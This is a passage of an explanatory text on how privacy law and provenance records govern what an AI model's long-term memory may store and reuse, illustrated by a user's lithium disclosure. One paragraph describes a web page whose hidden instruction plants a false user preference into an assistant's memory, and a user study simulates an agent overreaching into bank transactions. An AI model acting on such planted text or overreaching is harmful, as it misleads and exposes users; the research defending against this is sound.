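A controller also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Three are plausible for a memory feature: the user's consent, necessity for performing a contract with the user, and the company's legitimate interests, unless the user's interests or rights override them. A legal basis for answering a question does not automatically cover remembering it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), treats "remembered" as a separate state of information, with its own questions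 about legal basis and retention. A company could argue that memory is necessary to the contract if the user signed up for an assistant that remembers. That argument is weaker if the assistant works well with memory off.

A company whose legal basis for using data was a contract or legitimate interests can try to show that a new purpose is compatible with the old one, but a company that relied on consent has much less room to do so. PANELFIT, a set of guidelines on data protection, explains that people always consent to specified purposes, so broadening those purposes later would be unfair and would mislead them. If Maya agreed that the company could remember her remarks to improve its answers, it can't rely on the compatibility test to use them for advertising. It has to ask her again or find another legal basis.

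Asking people again for consent can make a new use of their information acceptable. In one of the Working Party's examples, a trekking company takes intimate photographs of eight customers on a holiday and shares them with the group for private use. Two years later, the manager wants some of them for the company's website, asks the people shown, and uses only the pictures of those who agree. The Working Party accepts this and contrasts it with a photo-sharing site that announces a new policy by email and treats everyone who fails to remove their pictures within 30 days as having agreed to any use. Users of that site have little real choice, because it dominates the market and already holds two years of their photos.

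In 2013, the Working Party said that a new legal basis could not by itself legitimise an incompatible use. The GDPR is more permissive. Article 6(4) exempts new processing from the compatibility test if it rests on the person's consent or on certain laws, so valid new consent can authorise even a purpose unrelated to the old one. But the principles in Article 5 still apply after someone has consented, including the duty to use no more data than necessary, as Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019).

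Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible new use needs a separate legal basis. Under Recital 50, it does not. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* calls this wording misleading and argues that every processing operation must satisfy Article 6, though the original basis will often cover the new use too. A cautious developer would follow Helbing, since doing so usually adds only a short analysis.

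### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) lists five factors that a controller must take into account, among others:

1. any link between the original purposes and the new ones
2. the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
3. the nature of the data, especially whether they belong to a specially protected category
4. the possible consequences for the person
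5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The *Digi* case shows how the test works. After a server failure in 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and forgot to delete the copy. Almost 18 months later, an ethical hacker got into Digi's systems and could access data on around 322,000 people. The Hungarian regulator fined the company about €248,000.

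The Court ruled that copying the data was "further processing", but not necessarily unlawful. Digi had collected the data to provide subscriptions, and correcting errors in the subscriber database helped it to do so. Customers could expect such a use, and nothing before the Court suggested that the data were sensitive or that the tests had harmed anyone. The Court left the final decision to the Hungarian court. It said that the factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and ensure that new uses do not depart from people's legitimate expectations.

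The Court added that compatibility is not at issue if the new purpose is identical to the old one. Even then, the company may not keep the data forever. Digi lost on this point because it kept the test database after the tests were finished, and the Court considered it irrelevant that this was an oversight. A memory can likewise be lawful when the assistant stores it and become unlawful once it no longer serves any purpose.

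The five factors have no set weights. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a law firm's commentary on *Digi*, suggests that satisfying one of them may be enough. That is hard to reconcile with Article 6(4), which requires the controller to consider all five, or with the Working Party, which applies them cumulatively. If one factor were enough, a close link between purposes could excuse a use that does serious harm.

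The Working Party also asks what a reasonable person in the same position would expect, given what is customary in that relationship. It rejects a purely formal comparison of the new use with the text of a privacy notice, because this would encourage companies to write longer and more legalistic notices. Some services by their nature lead people to expect stricter confidentiality, and the Working Party's examples include email, diaries and "life-logging" applications. An assistant that people consult about their medicines, work and friends seems to belong in this group.

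### Health data

Article 9 prohibits processing certain categories of data, including health data, unless one of its exceptions applies. To process such data, a controller needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. The exceptions do not include an ordinary contract or the company's legitimate interests. For a commercial assistant, the most realistic exception is *explicit* consent, which requires an express statement from the person.

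Maya's remark almost certainly counts as health data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines don't need a prescription. Naming a drug that treats bipolar disorder reveals more than such an order does. Derived memories count too, so rewriting the remark as "Maya is dealing with a mental health condition" would not take it outside Article 9.

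Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion open to the public. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU held that this did not entitle Meta, Facebook's parent company, to process other data about his orientation for personalised advertising, including data from other websites and apps. By the same reasoning, if Maya gave a public talk about living with bipolar disorder, that would not entitle the company to exploit what she had told her assistant in private.

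Article 9 is hardest to comply with when the information is about someone else's health. If Maya mentions that her sister is pregnant, Maya cannot give explicit consent on her sister's behalf, and the sister may not know that the assistant exists. None of the other exceptions clearly fits an assistant that stores the fact. Once the company's software extracts the pregnancy and files it for later use, it is harder to argue that the company should escape liability because Maya typed the fact unprompted.

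### Three uses of what Maya said

The table applies the five factors to the ibuprofen warning, the rent letter, and advertising. It assumes that the company relied on a contract or on legitimate interests under Article 6, so the compatibility test is available. Any reuse of the lithium information must also satisfy Article 9.

| Factor | Answer about painkillers | Message to the landlord | Advertising |
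|---|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, since both concern the safety of medicines | Weak | None |
| Context and relationship | She would expect the assistant to help | She would expect discretion unless she asks to mention it | She spoke to get an answer, not to be profiled |
| Nature of the data | Health data | Health data | Health data |
| Consequences | Protects her from a dangerous combination | The landlord may infer a diagnosis and treat her differently | Adverts may expose her condition or exploit it |
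| Safeguards | Only she sees the answer | She approves the exact wording first | Separate opt-in, time limits, exclusion of health data |
| Likely result | Compatible | Incompatible without her approval | Incompatible |

The company could defend the painkiller warning in two ways. If its stated purpose was to answer Maya's later questions using what she had told it, the warning serves that purpose, and under *Digi* the compatibility test is unnecessary. If a regulator read the purpose more narrowly, as checking one particular combination of drugs, the factors would still favour the warning. The Working Party considers a carmaker that discovers a dangerous fault and gets the owners' addresses from the national vehicle registry. It finds this use likely to be compatible, largely because it protects the owners, even though a third party receives their data. The warning also protects Maya, and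 nobody else receives it.

The legal case is weakest under Article 9. If the company switched memory on by default, it may never have obtained explicit consent to store the fact that Maya takes lithium. Even a warning that could save her from poisoning would then rely on data the company had no right to keep. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests doesn't apply, because it covers only people who are physically or legally incapable of consenting, and the company can ask Maya.

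The message to the landlord is more open to argument, because a company could say that its purpose was always to carry out Maya's requests, including her request for a persuasive letter. But official examples treat sharing data with a new recipient as a serious matter. The European Commission's page on reusing data describes a bank that may use a client's data to check eligibility for a better loan, but needs explicit consent to share the same data with insurance firms. The Working Party is similarly critical of two government departments that share medical examination results. In its example, a candidate fails one department's examination, and two years later the other department rejects the candidate because of that result. Both departments were assessing fitness for work, so their purposes were much more closely linked than Maya's medicines and her rent.

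Sending the letter without her approval is therefore probably unlawful, though no court has ruled on such a case. Showing her a draft is less serious, because the landlord has not yet seen the sentence about lithium. If she then clearly agrees to send him that sentence, the company can rely on her consent.

Advertising is the clearest of the three. In one of the Working Party's examples, a doctor gives the details of recently discharged patients to his wife, who sells them "Get Well Quick" holidays. The purpose is commercial, the data are sensitive and the patients expected confidentiality, so the use is likely to be incompatible. Choosing adverts based on Maya's medication is likely to be incompatible for the same reasons, even if the company never passes the data to an advertiser.

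Some customer profiling is acceptable. The Working Party compares a shop that secretly predicts pregnancies from purchases with a gardening chain whose customers opt in to personalised discounts. The chain offers one customer a new lawnmower just as her old one begins to fail. It explains how it chooses its offers, and lawnmowers reveal little about anyone's private life. Health facts in an agent's memory are much more like the pregnancy prediction than the lawnmower offer.

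Consent would not permit unlimited use of personal data for advertising either. In *Schrems*, the Court ruled that the principle of data minimisation prevents a platform from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type". Schrems's lawyer, Katharina Raabe-Stuppnig, told Fortune (2024) that Meta could use only a small part of its data for advertising, even where users consent. The amount is her prediction, because the Court did not specify how much data Meta may use. But the limit applies whatever the legal basis, as PPC Land reports. It would apply equally to an AI company that fed years of memories into an advertising system. *Schrems* did not decide whether advertising is compatible with running a social network or an assistant, so the five factors remain the best guide to that question.

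### Changes in the EU and Britain

The EU is revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes its aim as cutting the cost of complying with several digital laws. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and make AI training easier. On the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Rudl argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the position weakens data protection and opens personal data to AI training.

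The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing test applies for now. Easier rules for training also wouldn't settle whether an assistant may mention Maya's lithium in a letter, because training changes a model's general behaviour, while memory retrieves a fact about a particular person.

Britain has already changed its version of the test through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which puts it in a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR. The Act keeps the five factors and adds a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible, such as responding to an emergency or safeguarding a vulnerable person. If the controller originally relied on consent, a new purpose generally requires new consent, with narrow exceptions. The Act also states that compatibility alone does not make processing lawful, which settles the dispute over recital 50 in Britain. These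 changes would not help a company that wanted to use information about Maya's medication for advertising.

### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, but California has a rule that resembles purpose limitation. Under section 7002 of the regulations that implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business may use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. That purpose must either match what consumers reasonably expect or be another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The business needs consent to use the information for any other purpose.

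Under the regulations, those expectations depend on factors such as the consumer's relationship with the business, the type of information, how the business obtained it, how clearly it disclosed its purposes and whether the involvement of other parties was apparent. For example, people who install a flashlight app don't expect it to collect their location. In Maya's case, the result is much the same as in Europe. She would expect the assistant to warn her about her medicines, but not to mention them to her landlord.

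At the federal level, the main tool is the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then also used them to target advertising. More than 140 million people provided this information. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty for deceiving its users and for violating an earlier FTC order.

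The FTC's argument was about what Twitter had told people, though the case resembles a purpose limitation case. An AI company that promised to use memories only for better answers and then used them for advertising could face the same deception charge. If it had disclosed the advertising prominently from the start, the charge would be much harder to make. In the EU, it would still need a legal basis for the advertising and explicit consent to use the health data.

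### Where the law and contextual integrity part

The second factor of the European test resembles contextual integrity, since both depend on what is customary in a particular relationship. But the GDPR mainly regulates the company's purposes, while contextual integrity applies to each flow of information, including flows the company never considered. Once a company has lawfully established the purpose of using memories to answer the same user's requests, purpose limitation does little to restrict which memory comes up in a given answer.

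The companion that interrupted karaoke to ask about an old low mood was arguably serving its purpose of responding to the user's feelings, and no general legal rule prohibits tactlessness. Other GDPR principles might help in some cases. For instance, storing a co-worker's diet as the user's own would violate the principle of accuracy.

In other cases, the law is stricter than ordinary norms. Hardly anyone would object if Maya's assistant remembered a colleague's nut allergy for the next dinner booking, but an allergy is health data, and the company doesn't have the colleague's explicit consent. A designer who followed only social norms could therefore break the law.

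So the legal test cannot replace the defaults for individual facts. It is most useful for ruling out whole classes of use, such as advertising based on health memories, before the software checks whether a particular fact suits a conversation.

### Can a general-purpose assistant have a specific purpose?

Purpose limitation assumes that a company knows what it will do with data when it collects it. Critics can argue that this makes no sense for an assistant whose value lies in handling requests nobody foresaw. When Maya mentioned her lithium, neither she nor the company could have listed her knee injury among the purposes. A notice that covered every possible request would be too vague to satisfy the law, while one that covered only drug interactions would make the assistant forget things its users want it to remember. If the company asked for new consent for each new use, users would tire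 of the requests and soon agree without reading them.

Regulators share part of this worry but draw the opposite conclusion. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office listed as a data protection risk the setting of overly broad purposes in order to allow for open-ended tasks. In 2013, the Working Party warned against weakening purpose limitation merely because "the reality of data processing has changed". It acknowledged that data can turn out to be useful in ways that neither side anticipated. This is why the law prohibits *incompatible* uses instead of limiting companies to the purposes they first wrote down.

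A purpose doesn't have to be limited to one topic. "Answering this user's own later requests" covers both medicines and restaurants, but it excludes advertising, training and unsolicited disclosures to other people. Maya can understand that boundary when she first uses the assistant, and a regulator can check whether the company respected it. Email, like the assistant, is useful for almost anything, yet people still expect their provider not to use the contents of their messages for unrelated purposes.

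But such a broad purpose leaves almost every use within the user's own conversations to the company's judgement, including some that users would dislike. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of messages sent on the user's behalf, because a new recipient requires a separate decision.

Software cannot make all these decisions alone either. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (Van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) describes "incompatibility" as an open-textured term, one whose meaning depends on the case. In the paper's system, privacy experts supply the legal judgements, such as which legal basis applies, and software uses them to determine whether an operation is lawful. The software periodically prompts the experts to review their judgements.

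Experts could not review every memory that an assistant retrieves, but a company could have them decide in advance whether to allow each kind of reuse, such as including health facts in messages to other people. The software would then have to classify each request, which requires a record of who disclosed the fact and what purpose the company stated at the time.

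## Choosing what to record when a fact is stored

When Maya mentions her lithium, the assistant's software has everything a later check could need: her account, the time, the list of people in the chat and the question she was asking. Weeks later, it has only what it saved in the memory item, so the developer must decide in advance how much of the conversation to keep, which details to store with the fact, and who supplies them.

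### Inspecting more than the system keeps

An agent often has to read far more than it needs to remember. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Do I have a meeting reminder?" The user wants only a yes or a no, but to answer, the agent may have to read a notification that contains a sender's name, a time, an office address, a phone number and the full message. Agents routinely copy such details into plans, summaries and memories, where later steps can reuse them.

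Chen and colleagues therefore separate what an agent may inspect as evidence from what it may retain. Their system translates the user's request into a small program that fixes what may be retained. (IR stands for "intermediate representation", the form that a compiler gives a program between source text and execution.) With T for the request and O for the material the agent observes, the system works in four steps:

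1. **P = Compile(T).** A small language model reads the request, but not the notification, and proposes what the user wants to find out. Conventional software turns the proposal into a program P. It can choose only from a registered list of targets, such as a meeting link or a tracking number. It refuses containers such as "message body", which would let everything through.
2. **B = Bind(P, O).** The software searches the notification for the evidence that each target requires.
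3. **C = Interpret(P, B).** It computes results of a fixed type, such as a yes or no, a count or a single link. Later calculations can use these results but cannot go back to the notification. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the result stays unresolved.
4. **A = Release(P, C).** It builds a new record from the outputs that P declares, and from nothing else.

The design has two formal properties. *Release confinement* means that every fact in the retained record belongs to a declared output and comes only from information that the program authorised for that output. The phone number cannot get through just because it was in the same notification as the reminder. *Purpose noninterference* concerns pairs of observations. Two notifications O₁ and O₂ are equivalent for a program, written O₁ ≡ₚ O₂, if they give the same result for every piece of evidence that the outputs depend on.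 In that case, the facts in the retained records are also the same:

O₁ ≡ₚ O₂ ⟹ Facts(A(O₁)) = Facts(A(O₂))

The proof goes through the program step by step. Each calculation is deterministic, so equal inputs give equal results through to the output. A reminder from a cancer clinic and one from a colleague therefore leave identical records, and no later reader can tell which one arrived.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 cases in three agent frameworks. It kept unauthorised information out of the record in 99.6% of cases and preserved what the task needed in 83.3%. It did both in 83.3% of cases, compared with 55.8% for Fides, the strongest competitor with similar privacy. Without the rule that builds the record only from declared outputs, the system kept unauthorised information out in 34.9% of cases, so most of the protection comes from building a new record instead of deleting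 sensitive parts from an existing text.

These properties hold for the compiled program, which may not match what the user meant. On 300 more complicated requests, the small model's proposals led to the right program in 194 cases, while those of a model with about 34 times as many parameters did so in 288. The requests in the main benchmark were so simple that a flat list of permitted fields did just as well as the full program. On 493 cases from PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark of agents' actions, the system's privacy score was 86.6%, though it still had the best combined score for privacy and helpfulness.

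Long-term memory poses a further problem because the system would store information for tasks that nobody has requested yet. Suppose Maya asks whether a cold remedy is safe with the medicines she takes, and the answer is yes. Purpose noninterference guarantees that a record of only this answer would be the same for a user who takes lithium and a user who takes nothing. If Maya takes lithium and later hurts her knee, the assistant would have no basis for warning her about ibuprofen.

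A developer can still apply the idea to memory by first deciding what a memory is for. If the purpose is to check whether later medicines are safe for Maya, the assistant needs the name of the drug and perhaps the dose, but not her psychiatrist's name or the complaint about work she made in the same message.

### The fields of a record

Eight fields cover most of what the later checks require. The table shows their values for both disclosures and the most suitable source for each field.

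| Field | Maya's remark | Ben's remark | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source conversation | Her chat about a cold remedy | His one-to-one chat with Maya's assistant | Platform |
| Speaker | Maya | Ben | Platform |
| Subject | Maya | Ben | Model |
| Audience | Maya | Ben and Maya | Platform, unless the speaker narrows it |
| Purpose | Checking that her medicines are safe | Unclear | Model, with correction by the speaker |
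| Stated terms | None | None | Speaker |
| Time | 5 October, 19:03 | 8 October, 12:40 | Platform |
| Said or inferred | Said | Said | Extraction software |

The stated terms can also include the version of the company's privacy notice that applied that day, because the legal test depends on the purpose the company gave at the time.

Developers can use an existing format for all this. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general model called PROV. *PROV-DM*, the formal specification, describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as a message or a memory item. An *activity*, such as a conversation, happens over time and uses or produces entities. In PROV, an *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

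*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) illustrates its model with a blogger who spots an apparent mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The blogger follows the recorded links from the chart to the calculation that produced it, and then to a government dataset that lacks the figures for one area. Similar links could connect a strange sentence in Maya's letter to the remark that caused it.

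Here is a full record of Maya's disclosure in PROV's notation. Terms that begin with "prov" belong to the standard, and the assistant's developer would have to define those that begin with "mem".

```
agent(mem:maya, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(mem:assistant, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
actedOnBehalfOf(mem:assistant, mem:maya)

activity(mem:chat412, 2026-10-05T19:02:00, 2026-10-05T19:09:00)
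wasAssociatedWith(mem:chat412, mem:maya, -,
    [prov:role='mem:speaker'])
wasAssociatedWith(mem:chat412, mem:assistant, -,
    [prov:role='mem:recipient'])

entity(mem:message3)
wasGeneratedBy(mem:message3, mem:chat412, 2026-10-05T19:03:00)
wasAttributedTo(mem:message3, mem:maya)

activity(mem:extract88, 2026-10-05T19:10:00, 2026-10-05T19:10:02)
wasAssociatedWith(mem:extract88, mem:assistant, -)
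used(mem:extract88, mem:message3, -)

entity(mem:item57, [prov:value="Maya takes lithium",
    mem:subject='mem:maya',
    mem:audience='mem:maya',
    mem:purpose="checking that medicines are safe for Maya",
    mem:purposeSetBy="model",
    mem:statedTerms="none",
    mem:basis="said"])
wasGeneratedBy(mem:item57, mem:extract88, 2026-10-05T19:10:02)
wasDerivedFrom(mem:item57, mem:message3)
```

The record first lists the people and software involved, then describes the chat, Maya's message, the extraction step and the resulting memory item. The last line links the item to the message. PROV has special labels for some of these links. If the software had copied her sentence word for word, the link would be a quotation. If Maya later stopped taking lithium, the updated item would be a revision of this one, and the old item would remain in the history.

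PROV can represent the conversation, the speaker and the time. It has no standard terms for an audience, a purpose or a promise of confidence, and it leaves roles such as "recipient" to each application. It allows attributes from other vocabularies, so the "mem" terms can be used with it. But two companies could follow the standard and still be unable to interpret the purposes recorded in each other's data.

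A detailed record can also reveal more than the fact it describes. Ana could learn a good deal from an entry showing that Ben had a private talk about work on 8 October, even with the news itself removed. The example above limits this exposure by storing a reference to Maya's message instead of its text, but the record still needs at least as much protection as the memory item.

### Said, reported or inferred

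The store might hold "Ben is leaving his job" because Ben said so in private, because Ana passed on a rumour, or because the assistant inferred it when Ben asked for help with his CV. If the source wasn't recorded, the assistant has to treat all three cases alike and keep the news from the group, even if Ben has already told everyone.

A missing source also makes answers worse. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe a person who mentions a first screenplay, then a project, then a recent work. All three remarks concern the same screenplay, but an assistant that stores them as separate sentences may count three. Their system, MemIR, stores exact passages from the conversation, search cues such as names and dates, and factual claims as different types of object. Every cue or claim x must point to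 at least one exact passage in the set of passages S:

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

Only claims may reach the answering model as facts. On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about very long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3 points, against 40.7 for the next best system. On questions where the right response is to say the information is missing, it scored 37.5 against 25.0. So keeping sources needn't make an assistant less useful, although on another benchmark several competitors scored higher than MemIR on questions that required combining several facts, as graded by a language model. The required link to a source passage doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a language model writes the claim and can misread the passage.

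He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, go further and record which of three kinds of claim each memory is. The first kind covers observed events and attributed reports, such as a message from an authenticated user. The second covers interpretations and other claims derived from recorded material. The third covers unverified material, such as unchecked retrieved text, hypotheses and what the model learned in training. Each claim also has a period of validity and a scope, which lists the permitted combinations of people, purposes and tasks.

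The central rule is that nothing derived from unverified material can later become an observed event or an attributed report. He and Yu give the example of a web page with a hidden instruction that includes the claim that the user prefers to share data publicly. A summary might record this as a fact about the user, and the assistant might later claim, "You asked me to share this information publicly." Under their rule, the instruction could never become something the user said, however many times it was summarised. Two memories count as independent support only if they trace back to entirely different sources, so three summaries of one chat with Ben count as one source.

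The researchers tested their software on 24 cases they wrote themselves. In 19 of them, the software should block or qualify a statement, and in the other five the statement was legitimate. A rule that checked only a source label let through 18 of the 19. The full set of checks let through none of the 19 and allowed all five legitimate statements. The label alone didn't show, for example, that a permission had expired, that the user had corrected a preference or that several records had a common source. The correct fields were already filled in for every case, and no language model was involved. The software also doesn't yet enforce the limits on tasks. The result supports recording more than a source label, but doesn't show whether a real system would fill in the extra fields correctly.

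Their design also handles deletion. If Maya deletes the chat about the cold remedy, the link from the memory item leads to an explicit marker showing that the source is unavailable. The software can then treat the item differently from one whose source it never recorded.

### Vague purposes and one-off choices

Purpose is the hardest field to word. Wording that is too narrow would block the ibuprofen warning, but "health" would arguably also cover a letter that cites Maya's health to explain her late rent. "Checking that medicines are safe for Maya" works better because it names an activity and the person it serves. The record could add an exclusion, such as "not for messages to others".

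The fact itself can become too general in the same way. *MemFail* (2026), a stress test for memory systems, counts it as an error when a stored preference for sushi becomes a preference for "Asian food". An assistant that broadened both fields could end up storing "Maya has a health condition", for use in "health matters". That entry would be too vague to support a warning about ibuprofen, but the assistant could still use it for the letter.

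Software can also mistake a single choice for a lasting preference. In the case of the vegetarian co-worker, the assistant recorded the wrong subject and also treated a request for one dinner as a permanent rule. Correcting the subject would not have fixed the second error, because "The user wants vegetarian restaurants" was true for that dinner but would be wrong a week later. The record therefore needs to show whether the evidence is a one-off choice or an explicit preference, and a one-off choice needs an expiry date, such as the day after the dinner.

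Such mistakes are common compared with use in the wrong context. Among the 1,079 memories that users judged, Zhang and colleagues list 55 that relied on too much inference, 33 that had the wrong level of detail and 15 that were wrong about whom or what a statement referred to, compared with 31 that were applied in the wrong context. Better fields could prevent many of these errors if a person or system fills them in correctly when a memory is stored.

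### Who fills in each field

The platform can record the time, the conversation, the accounts and the people present without asking anyone or interpreting what was said. It can still misidentify the speaker, for instance if Maya's sister borrows her phone. A list of participants also doesn't show whether Ben regarded the conversation as confidential.

A language model can estimate the subject and the purpose, again without effort from the user, but less reliably. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a comparable task, in which a model sorted software tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting files. On 100 unseen tools, many chosen for being ambiguous or risky, the model agreed with people on the main action in 90% of cases and on the sensitivity of the data in 78%. In a simulation where users had forbidden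 a whole category, the model's labels failed to block 14% of the tools in it.

Yan also had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs. Each of ten clear tools kept the same labels on every run. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools only from 14% to 11%, because the model assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. The purpose of a casual remark is probably no easier to classify than a tool that comes with a written description.

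Deciding whether to store something at all is similarly difficult. Zhang and colleagues' system, ConMem, simulates future requests to decide whether to keep a memory. Its decisions matched users' decisions 75.2% of the time, but storing everything would have matched them 72.2% of the time because users accepted most of the memories. On a measure that gives accepted and rejected memories equal weight as groups, ConMem scored 64.2%, while guessing would score 50%.

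A model's guess is therefore reasonable for fields where a mistake does little harm. But if the guess determines whether the landlord may be told about the lithium, and two labels are plausible, the software should choose the stricter one.

The record should also show who set each field, as the line "purposeSetBy" does in Maya's entry. A later check could then rely on an audience the platform recorded while treating a guessed purpose with caution. Wang and colleagues call the way a record came about its *provenance origin*. They distinguish it from protection against later tampering, which requires techniques such as cryptographic binding. PROV can express provenance origin more generally, because it lets developers bundle a set of statements and describe the provenance of the bundle itself.

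### What a preview tells the user

Only the speaker can reliably state the terms on which they shared a fact, but they may misunderstand the rule they choose. One remedy is a preview, which shows one use that the rule allows and one that it blocks. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni and Shahid (2026) analyse how much these two examples can reveal.

Suppose someone buys a desk to fit a temporary workspace. A preview shows that the assistant may use this purchase to suggest a matching shelf, but may not conclude that the buyer generally likes pale wood. Both examples fit a rule that limits use of the purchase to that workspace. They also fit a rule that allows its use for any task, including choosing furniture for a new home, and the buyer may care which rule applies.

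In Tonni and Shahid's model, a rule has up to three settings:

- *recall*: whether the assistant may state the fact when asked
- *recommendation scope*: whether it may use the fact for no recommendations, for the original task only, or for any task
- *preference use*: whether it may treat the fact as a lasting preference, which is possible only if the person stated one explicitly

A one-off choice therefore has 2 × 3 = 6 valid rules, and an explicit preference has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The assistant may never apply the fact to another person or infer a personality trait from it.

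The analysis covers 16 possible requests, which combine two people, two tasks and four purposes. For the desk, the intended rule allows recall and recommendations for the original task. It permits three of the 16 requests and blocks 13, so an editor that shows one permitted and one blocked example could produce 3 × 13 = 39 different previews. In 36 of them, every valid rule blocks the blocked example, so the user learns nothing from it about the rule they chose. On average, 3.2 of the six rules remain possible after a preview, and no preview leaves only one. For the corresponding rule about an explicit preference, 44 of 48 previews have the same weakness. All 12 example scenarios that Tonni and Shahid wrote themselves also have it.

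A few more tests solve the problem. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of remaining rules, so distinguishing K rules requires at least ⌈log₂ K⌉ tests. The six rules therefore need at least three tests and the twelve need at least four, and these numbers are enough. For the one-off choice, the tests cover recall, a recommendation for the original task and a recommendation for a different task. The numbers grow once settings depend on each other. A larger version with expiry dates and handovers to another person has 25 or 77 rules, for which a fixed list needs six or nine tests, respectively.

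An efficient set of tests may miss the user's main concern. For an explicit preference, the two tests that split the rules most evenly do not rule out any of the three recommendation scopes. A single question about a different task would settle whether the fact can carry over. For Maya, a useful preview would show the assistant considering that she takes lithium when it checks a painkiller, and leaving this out of a letter to her landlord. If the blocked example were instead the assistant calling her an anxious person, she would not learn whether the letter would mention lithium.

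Tonni and Shahid also ran a pilot with 20 classmates and friends. The participants chose a rule for the desk, saw a preview with an uninformative example of a blocked use, and predicted what the rule would do about a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new flat. Ten of the 20 were wrong or unsure about at least one. None of these ten said that the outcomes matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. Some people expected their rule to allow uses that it blocked, and others expected it to block uses that it allowed. The pilot suggests that people misread these rules, but the sample was tiny and half the participants finished in 41 seconds or less. It also cannot show that better examples would help, because nobody saw a better preview for comparison.

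### Recognising when a task has ended

A rule such as "only for this task" works only if the software can detect whether a new request continues the old task. Tonni and Shahid wrote 48 pairs of fictional requests, half about the same task and half about different ones, and tested three methods on 24 held-out pairs. Comparing the tasks' exact names matched only three of the 12 same-task pairs. Comparing the meaning of the texts numerically, as vector stores do, matched 23 of the 24 pairs, so it must have wrongly matched at least 11 of the 12 different-task pairs.

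A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did much better. It recognised 11 of the 12 continuing tasks and never joined two different ones. This is encouraging for rules like Maya's, where the question about her knee never mentions lithium or a cold remedy. But the test was small, and an AI system helped draft the correct answers, which were checked only by a second AI pass. The tasks were also fictional and fairly clear. It is harder to tell whether a letter about late rent continues an earlier conversation about being ill and unable to work.

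Tonni and Shahid's prototype asks users to confirm which task a request belongs to, so a model doesn't have to judge. This is more predictable but creates extra work for users, and the prototype blocked all 12 requests in which a continuing task had a new name. A sensible compromise is to let a model make that judgement if only Maya will see the answer, and to ask her if the fact is about to leave the conversation.

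### Rules that only postpone the decision

People could also set general rules once, instead of a rule for each fact. Yan tested this approach for agents' actions with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or rejected every action. In another, a model decided which actions to refer to the participants. The third group started by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including access to private information.

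The group with rules had the weakest protection, blocking 97 of its 245 overreach actions (about 40%), while the group that reviewed every action for approval blocked about 60%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group with rules also blocked less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

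Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. In the private information category, "never" would have stopped every overreach action without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 later let the agent read private messages.

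Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But they didn't reliably save time in a session of this length once setup time was included. Participants felt similarly in control in all three groups, so satisfaction with a settings page is weak evidence of the protection it provides. The day was simulated and had no real consequences, and Yan recruited some of the people in the rules group later than the others, though the initial random sample gave a similar result. It is also unclear from the study why people with rules said yes more often.

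For memory, this is a reason not to ask Maya to choose between "allow", "ask" and "never" for all her health facts. When the agent stores the fact about lithium, it would be more useful to offer her a specific limit, such as using that fact only for questions about her medicines. If she doesn't answer, the default can still keep it out of messages to other people.

Ben's case is different because the assistant can talk to him when he shares his news, but may not be able to reach him when Ana asks about the autumn. If he answers "ask me first", the assistant has to stay silent until he replies. It would do better to ask him during the private chat whether the news is only for Maya, and record his answer as the terms of the disclosure.

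## Attaching usage rules to data: sticky policies and purpose-based access control

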